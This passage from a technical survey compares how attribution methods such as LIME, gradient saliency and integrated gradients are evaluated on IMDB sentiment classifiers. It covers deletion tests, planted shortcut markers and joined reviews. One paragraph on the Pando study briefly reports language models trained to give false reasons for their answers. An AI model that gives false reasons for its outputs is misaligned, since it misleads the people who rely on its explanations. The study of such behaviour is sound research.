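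The tasks included question answering, so the result may not carry over fully to film reviews. If a sentiment classifier behaves like this, an excellent ranking can get a poor deletion score. Suppose a ranking removes every sentiment word in the first tenth of the deletions, and the classifier keeps returning 0.90 for the neutral words that remain. The other nine tenths of the curve then add 0.81 to the area. A worse ranking could get a lower, and therefore better, score just because it leaves fragments that the classifier is less certain about.

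Insertion and sufficiency are more prone to this than the early part of a deletion curve, because they start from fragments. *Look at the Variance!* favours deletion for the related reason that the first pixels added to a blank image affect the insertion score disproportionately. Its text test stops after 20 deletions, which avoids most of the nonsense but leaves the lower part of the ranking untested.

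Hase and colleagues object to out-of-distribution text in the tests as well as in the explanations. Earlier tests typically deleted words or replaced them with a fixed value, which produces such text. They argue that an explanation should mean what readers naturally take it to mean, which they call social alignment. A reader told that a word was important will assume this reflects something the classifier learned about reviews, when it can instead reflect an arbitrary reaction to mask tokens.

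### The case for deleting words anyway

Deletion tests still have advantages over comparisons with human rationales, because they need no annotators and work on misclassified reviews. When a classifier labels a negative review positive, a correct explanation identifies the words that caused the error. That explanation scores well in a deletion test, but a comparison with human rationales would penalise it.

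Comparing a method with a random ranking partly controls for the effect of strange text. If removing a method's top 20 words lowers the probability much more than removing 20 random words, missing words in general cannot account for the difference. None of the three IMDB benchmarks includes a random ranking for text, although *Look at the Variance!* includes one for images.

Training the classifier on masked text, as Hase and colleagues propose, deals with the objection more directly. This does not help someone who needs to explain an existing classifier, but researchers comparing attribution methods choose their own classifier and can train it this way. None of the IMDB benchmarks describes such training, which would improve them with little extra effort.

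Training the classifier on reviews with words deleted would not make the comparison neutral. It would familiarise the classifier with LIME's samples as well as the partial reviews used in the test, so it might well help LIME more than it helps a gradient calculated at the intact review. Researchers would also need to confirm the resulting ranking on an ordinary classifier. Tests in which researchers know in advance what the classifier uses avoid deletion.

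### Two criteria can disagree and both be right

Even perfect measurements would not always produce the same winner. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but a list of scores does not fix what it asserts. They divide eight existing criteria into three groups according to the claim each one tests:

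- The scores predict or track how much the output changes. Infidelity, which measures the squared error of these predictions, belongs here.
- The output depends on the top-scored words. Comprehensiveness tests this, as does the deletion score.
- The top-scored words are enough to support the output. Sufficiency and insertion test this.

Their proof that these claims can conflict uses a classifier with four inputs, which we can think of as words. The output is 20 for the intact text, and removing word 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Explanation A gives the words exactly these scores, while B and C rank other words highest. Infidelity here is the average squared difference between a word's score and the drop in output from removing that word alone.

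| Explanation | Scores of words 1 to 4 | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one of the three criteria. Word 1 is the most important single word in the full text, but keeping only words 1 and 2 gives an output of 1, while keeping only words 2 and 3 gives 7. Removing words 3 and 4 together lowers the output most. All the values are exact and involve no random sampling, so none of the three criteria is mistaken.

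A theorem in *DeepFaith* also does not cover this example. Guo and colleagues prove that one explanation would be best on all ten of their criteria if word scores exist whose sums correctly order the effects of removing any two sets of words. No such scores exist here. The effects of removing single words require the scores to decrease from word 1 to word 4, so words 1 and 2 together must outscore words 3 and 4. Yet removing words 3 and 4 lowers the output by 19, while removing words 1 and 2 lowers it by only 14. Any classifier can violate the condition if words interact strongly enough in it, as they may in phrases like "not good".

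Shanklin and colleagues distinguish such conflicts from cases in which two procedures are meant to measure the same quantity but give different answers. In those cases at least one procedure must be wrong, so the measurements need checking. Much of the disagreement on IMDB is of this second kind or comes from unequal settings. Ten samples are too few for LIME however one interprets its scores, and discarding the sign of a gradient puts gradient saliency at a disadvantage in any test that removes supporting words first. A conflict between insertion and deletion on the same classifier, with enough samples and matching replacements, would be of the first kind. A moderator who wants to know which phrases a positive verdict depends on should use deletion, while an editor who wants a short excerpt that carries the verdict should use insertion.

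They leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the claim being tested or part of how it is measured. For film reviews it can be either. A test of how the classifier would have judged the review had the writer left a phrase out has to cut the phrase and close the gap, so inserting zeros is a measurement error. Zeros are a reasonable reference for testing what a word's embedding contributes at its position, because closing the gap changes too much.

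## Tests in which the right answer is known

Deletion tests estimate faithfulness from how a classifier's output changes when words are removed, because nobody knows the correct scores for an ordinary review. Some researchers instead design experiments so that they know which words the classifier must be using, then check whether each attribution method finds them. Knowing which words determine the labels in the data isn't enough, because a model may have learned to use something else, as Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) point out in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*.

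### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers on data with a planted shortcut, a simple rule that gives away the label. They added made-up tokens, or markers, to the vocabulary and inserted them at random positions into copies of real texts. Each copy got the label that its markers prescribed, whatever the original author had written. The copies enlarged the training data by 20 per cent. The experiment used three rules:

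| Rule | What determines the label | Markers to find |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | which of two class markers is present | 1 |
| Token in context | the class marker, but only if a separate context marker is also present | 2 |
| Ordered pair | which of the two class markers comes first | 2 |

For rules with two markers, the researchers also put only one of the markers into some of the ordinary texts and left the labels unchanged. One marker alone therefore doesn't predict the label, so the classifier has to learn the combination.

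Two checks confirmed that the classifiers relied on the markers. On new texts that all contained markers, classifiers trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7 per cent correctly. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50 per cent on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. On ordinary IMDB reviews, training on the mixed data lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points or less on average, so the classifiers had still learned about sentiment.

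If an enthusiastic review has a marker that also prescribes "positive", the classifier has two sources of evidence, and these checks don't show that the marker was decisive. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with markers that always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

They used two metrics. Precision is the share of the markers that appear among a method's top k tokens, where k is the number of markers. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all of them. If a method ranks one marker first and the other thirtieth, its precision on that review is 0.5 and its rank is 30. The researchers reversed rankings where necessary so that positive scores always supported the prediction, which avoids the class mix-ups that may have affected other comparisons.

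### Results on IMDB

The test used BERT and a bidirectional LSTM as classifiers on SST-2, IMDB and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table shows the precision scores on IMDB. The integrated gradients row is for logits and 1,000 steps, with a baseline of mask tokens for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM. The LIME row is for 3,000 samples with words deleted.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
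|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient saliency, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient works best for both two-marker rules, and its mean rank of 2 is the best possible. On the LSTM, it typically identifies only one of the two markers, and LIME and integrated gradients do better. LIME is the most dependable method in the table because its score never falls below 0.73. Random scoring would identify almost no markers in texts this long.

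A method's settings can matter more than the choice of method. On BERT, gradient saliency ranks first or last on the ordered pair depending on how one reduces the gradient to a single number. Integrated gradients finds the single marker in 99 per cent of reviews when the baseline is made of mask tokens, but in only 28 per cent when it is made of padding tokens. When LIME replaces words with the unknown-word token, its precision for the ordered pair on BERT rises from 0.44 with 100 samples, which is below gradient times input, to 0.71 with 3,000.

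Bastings and colleagues found that, across all datasets, LIME usually worked better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than when it used the mask token or deleted them. They suggest this is because the unknown-word token appeared during the classifiers' training on the task, whereas the mask token did not appear during BERT's. The choice makes less difference on IMDB, where deletion did slightly better with BERT.

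LIME's misses on BERT also suggest that it sometimes detected a marker but gave it the wrong sign. Its precision for the context rule was 0.78, so it missed a marker in at most 44 per cent of reviews. Its mean rank was 96, so the missed marker in those reviews must have ranked about 216th or lower on average. The ranks of random scores suggest that the reviews have roughly 240 tokens, so the missed marker was usually near the bottom and probably had a strongly negative score. Ranking tokens by the absolute size of their scores might have found it. Part of the L2 norm's lead over LIME may therefore come from ignoring signs, which helps in this test but hurts in deletion tests.

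### Why two gradient scores fail on BERT

On BERT, the L2 norm scores 0.99 and the mean scores 0.41, although both summarise the same gradient. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy than the LSTM's because BERT has residual connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. That could explain why the norm does well on BERT, but not why the mean does badly.

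BERT's design offers a likely reason. Before its first layer, BERT normalises each token's embedding by subtracting the average of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Adding the same number to every entry, or multiplying all of them by 1.1, therefore makes no difference to anything that follows. The derivative is zero in any direction that makes no difference, so for every token

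Σ_k g_k = 0 and Σ_k g_k e_k = 0

where e is the embedding just before normalisation and g is the gradient there. The first sum is the mean gradient multiplied by the number of dimensions, and the second is gradient times input. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the normalisation, both scores are zero for every word, and the software returns little more than rounding errors.

Rounding errors tend to be largest where the gradient is largest, but their sign is arbitrary. A marker with a very large gradient should therefore rank near the top in about half of the reviews and near the bottom in the rest. The results fit this well. Gradient times input ranked the single marker first in 59 per cent of IMDB reviews. If it ranked the marker last in the others, the mean rank in 240-token reviews would be about 99; the measured mean is 106. For the mean gradient, the same calculation gives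 142, and the measured mean is 132.

Results for integrated gradients with a zero baseline also support this explanation. Shrinking BERT's embeddings doesn't change the output until they reach zero, so the method should give the same scores as gradient times input, multiplied by a constant. The two methods do have identical precision on BERT for all nine combinations of dataset and rule. The explanation is still an inference, because Bastings and colleagues do not state exactly where in the network they take the embedding. If it is right, the failure of gradient times input on BERT is weak evidence about gradients in general.

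### Actors' names as shortcuts

Made-up tokens are unusual, so a method could find them just by favouring rare words. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, avoided this problem by using actors' names. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify two-sentence excerpts from IMDB reviews. They inserted an actor's name into 0.3 per cent of the training excerpts, so that the actor appeared only in positive reviews or only in negative ones. When they put the name of an actor linked to negative reviews into positive test reviews, accuracy fell from 84 to 54 per cent.

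They then compared the scores of the "bad" name with those of a random name in the same 1,000 positive reviews. The random name was a control, since a method that highlights any name would score both similarly. LIME, with 3,000 samples, separated the two better than integrated gradients did, however common the shortcut was in training. The test did not include plain gradient saliency or gradient times input. It is also less exact than the test with made-up markers, because the name changed only some of the predictions, so a low score may be correct for the rest.

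### Two reviews joined into one

Another approach is to join a positive review and a negative one. Evidence for "positive" should then lie mostly in the positive review, and the researchers know where that review begins and ends. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) used an early version of this test, based only on where the highest-scored word fell.

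Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, measured how much of the total credit falls on the correct part. Their main aim was to introduce a modified type of language model that produces its own explanations, but they also tested standard methods on ordinary transformers. For IMDB, they built 500 texts, each from two reviews cut to 256 tokens, in random order. They used only reviews that the classifier still labelled correctly after the cut, with at least 75 per cent confidence. For each class, they calculated

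share = positive scores in the review of that class / positive scores in the whole text

and averaged the shares for the two classes. Scores that ignore the content would give about 50 per cent.

The table shows these results next to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which the researchers measured by masking tokens in ordinary reviews. Sequential integrated gradients is a variant that handles one word at a time. All values are percentages or percentage points.

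| Classifier and method | Credit on the correct review (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, LIME | 60.15 | 51.45 | 6.07 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 49.42 | 18.29 | 16.96 |
| BERT, sequential integrated gradients | 59.09 | 29.34 | 14.05 |
| BERT, Shapley value sampling | 71.29 | 58.29 | 2.44 |
| RoBERTa, LIME | 50.81 | 21.07 | 8.32 |
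| RoBERTa, gradient times input | 47.20 | 16.15 | 11.53 |
| RoBERTa, sequential integrated gradients | 59.04 | 38.14 | 2.13 |

LIME beats gradient times input on every measure. But Wang and colleagues computed gradients for the sum of the word, position and type embeddings, which is the vector that BERT normalises, so gradient times input should be zero for every word. Its result of 49.42 is what rounding errors would produce.

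Sequential integrated gradients competes better with LIME. On BERT, LIME scores 22 points higher on comprehensiveness but only 1 point higher on joined reviews. LIME and the comprehensiveness test both mask words, but the joined-review test does not, so the shared masking may account for much of LIME's larger lead. On RoBERTa, LIME does worse than sequential integrated gradients on all three measures and barely beats chance on joined reviews. Wang and colleagues do not explain this drop, but it shows that LIME's good results on BERT do not extend to all similar transformers.

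Sampling noise could also have lowered LIME's score on joined reviews, because the test adds up the positive scores of all 512 tokens. With 3,000 samples, the random error in each score might be about 0.005. Even words with no effect would then add an average of 0.002 each to the positive total, or about 0.5 per review. If the words that matter have a total score of 0.5, all in the correct review, that review would receive about 1.0/1.5, or 67 per cent, of the positive total instead of 100. The test may therefore underrate LIME's top-scored words.

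Even a perfect method would not reach 100 per cent, because many reviews mix praise and criticism. If a fifth of the evidence in each review contradicts its label, a perfect method would reach 80 per cent.

The test also cannot assess gradient saliency with the L2 norm, the best method for finding markers in BERT. For a classifier with one output, the norm is the same for both classes. If 70 per cent of the saliency falls on the positive review, the share on the matching review is 70 per cent for "positive" and 30 per cent for "negative", which averages to 50. Attention weights scored exactly 50 in every experiment for the same reason.

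### TextFocus and its mosaics

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, call their joined texts mosaics. A mosaic contains four sentences from SST-2, or two complete IMDB reviews of fewer than 256 tokens. Half of the texts belong to the class being explained. The metric gives credit for positive scores in those texts and for negative scores in the others:

TextFocus = (positive scores in the class + size of negative scores outside it) / size of all scores

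The calculation first divides each text's total by its length so that long texts do not dominate. The published formula keeps the minus sign on negative scores, which would make correct scores cancel out, so the calculation presumably used their absolute values.

Mariotti and colleagues tested six explanation methods on DistilBERT. Integrated gradients did best overall, but its lead came from a third dataset, tweets labelled with emotions.

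| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |

On film reviews, the two methods are practically tied. Gradient saliency, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and a gradient-based version of SHAP all scored close to 0.5, the chance level. Mariotti and colleagues used the mean for gradient saliency, so normalisation probably cancelled it here too. As a check, they ran integrated gradients on a network with random weights, and its average on SST-2 fell from 0.91 to 0.51, so the metric evidently measures something the classifier has learned.

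LIME scored 0.852 here, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 61.11 per cent for LIME on DistilBERT. The two scores come from different formulas and different texts. Cutting a long review to 256 tokens may remove the final verdict, while the short reviews in TextFocus are complete. Mariotti and colleagues also fitted LIME with a lasso regression, which removes much of the noise by setting many small coefficients to zero.

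### Hidden rules in 720 language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help people or programs predict what a model will do. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each rule was a small decision tree that used one to four of ten listed attributes. The tasks were choosing a car, choosing a film and spotting policy violations. None of them used film reviews, and the film task described each film by facts such as genre, running time and budget.

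A second language model received ten of a trained model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability method, and predicted the rest. When the trained models gave no explanations of their own, it predicted 75.0 per cent correctly from the ten decisions alone. Adding gradient saliency, with the L2 norm summed over each attribute's tokens, raised this to 77.9 per cent. Relevance patching, a related method with modified backward passes, raised it to 79.7 per cent. Among methods that use the network's internals, only gradient attribution helped consistently, including when the models gave false reasons for their answers.

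Gradient saliency gave a larger gain in identifying which attributes the rule used, raising F1 from 61.6 to 73.6 per cent. This supports the finding that the L2 norm locates decisive inputs in transformers. However, *Pando* did not include LIME, so it does not show that gradients are better than perturbation.

### From markers to real sentiment, and the missing Grad-CAM

A planted marker has the same effect in every review, while "good" can be praise, part of "not good" or a description of a character. Sentiment evidence is also spread over many words. Finding one dominant token is therefore easier than ranking dozens of weak ones, and it suits LIME, whose top scores in a long review are much more reliable than the rest. Even a second marker can change the result. For the LSTM on IMDB reviews, gradient times input found every marker when there was one per review, but only 35 per cent under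 the context rule, which uses two. Bastings and colleagues also trained each classifier only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

Joined reviews use real language, but almost no reviewer writes a complete positive review followed by a complete negative one, and the classifiers were not trained on such texts. The tests also leave out reviews that the classifier misclassified or classified with low confidence, and these are often the ones that most need explaining.

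None of these text experiments includes Grad-CAM, but comparable tests exist for images. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple shapes on crowded backgrounds unrelated to the class, so the researchers can reasonably assume that the network uses the shape. A marker test for Grad-CAM on a text CNN would need little more than the existing protocol and a different classifier. It would also show how much the filters blur the explanation. If Grad-CAM gave all five words in a filter's window the same score, breaking the tie at random would find the marker in only one review out of five, even though Grad-CAM had located the right phrase every time.
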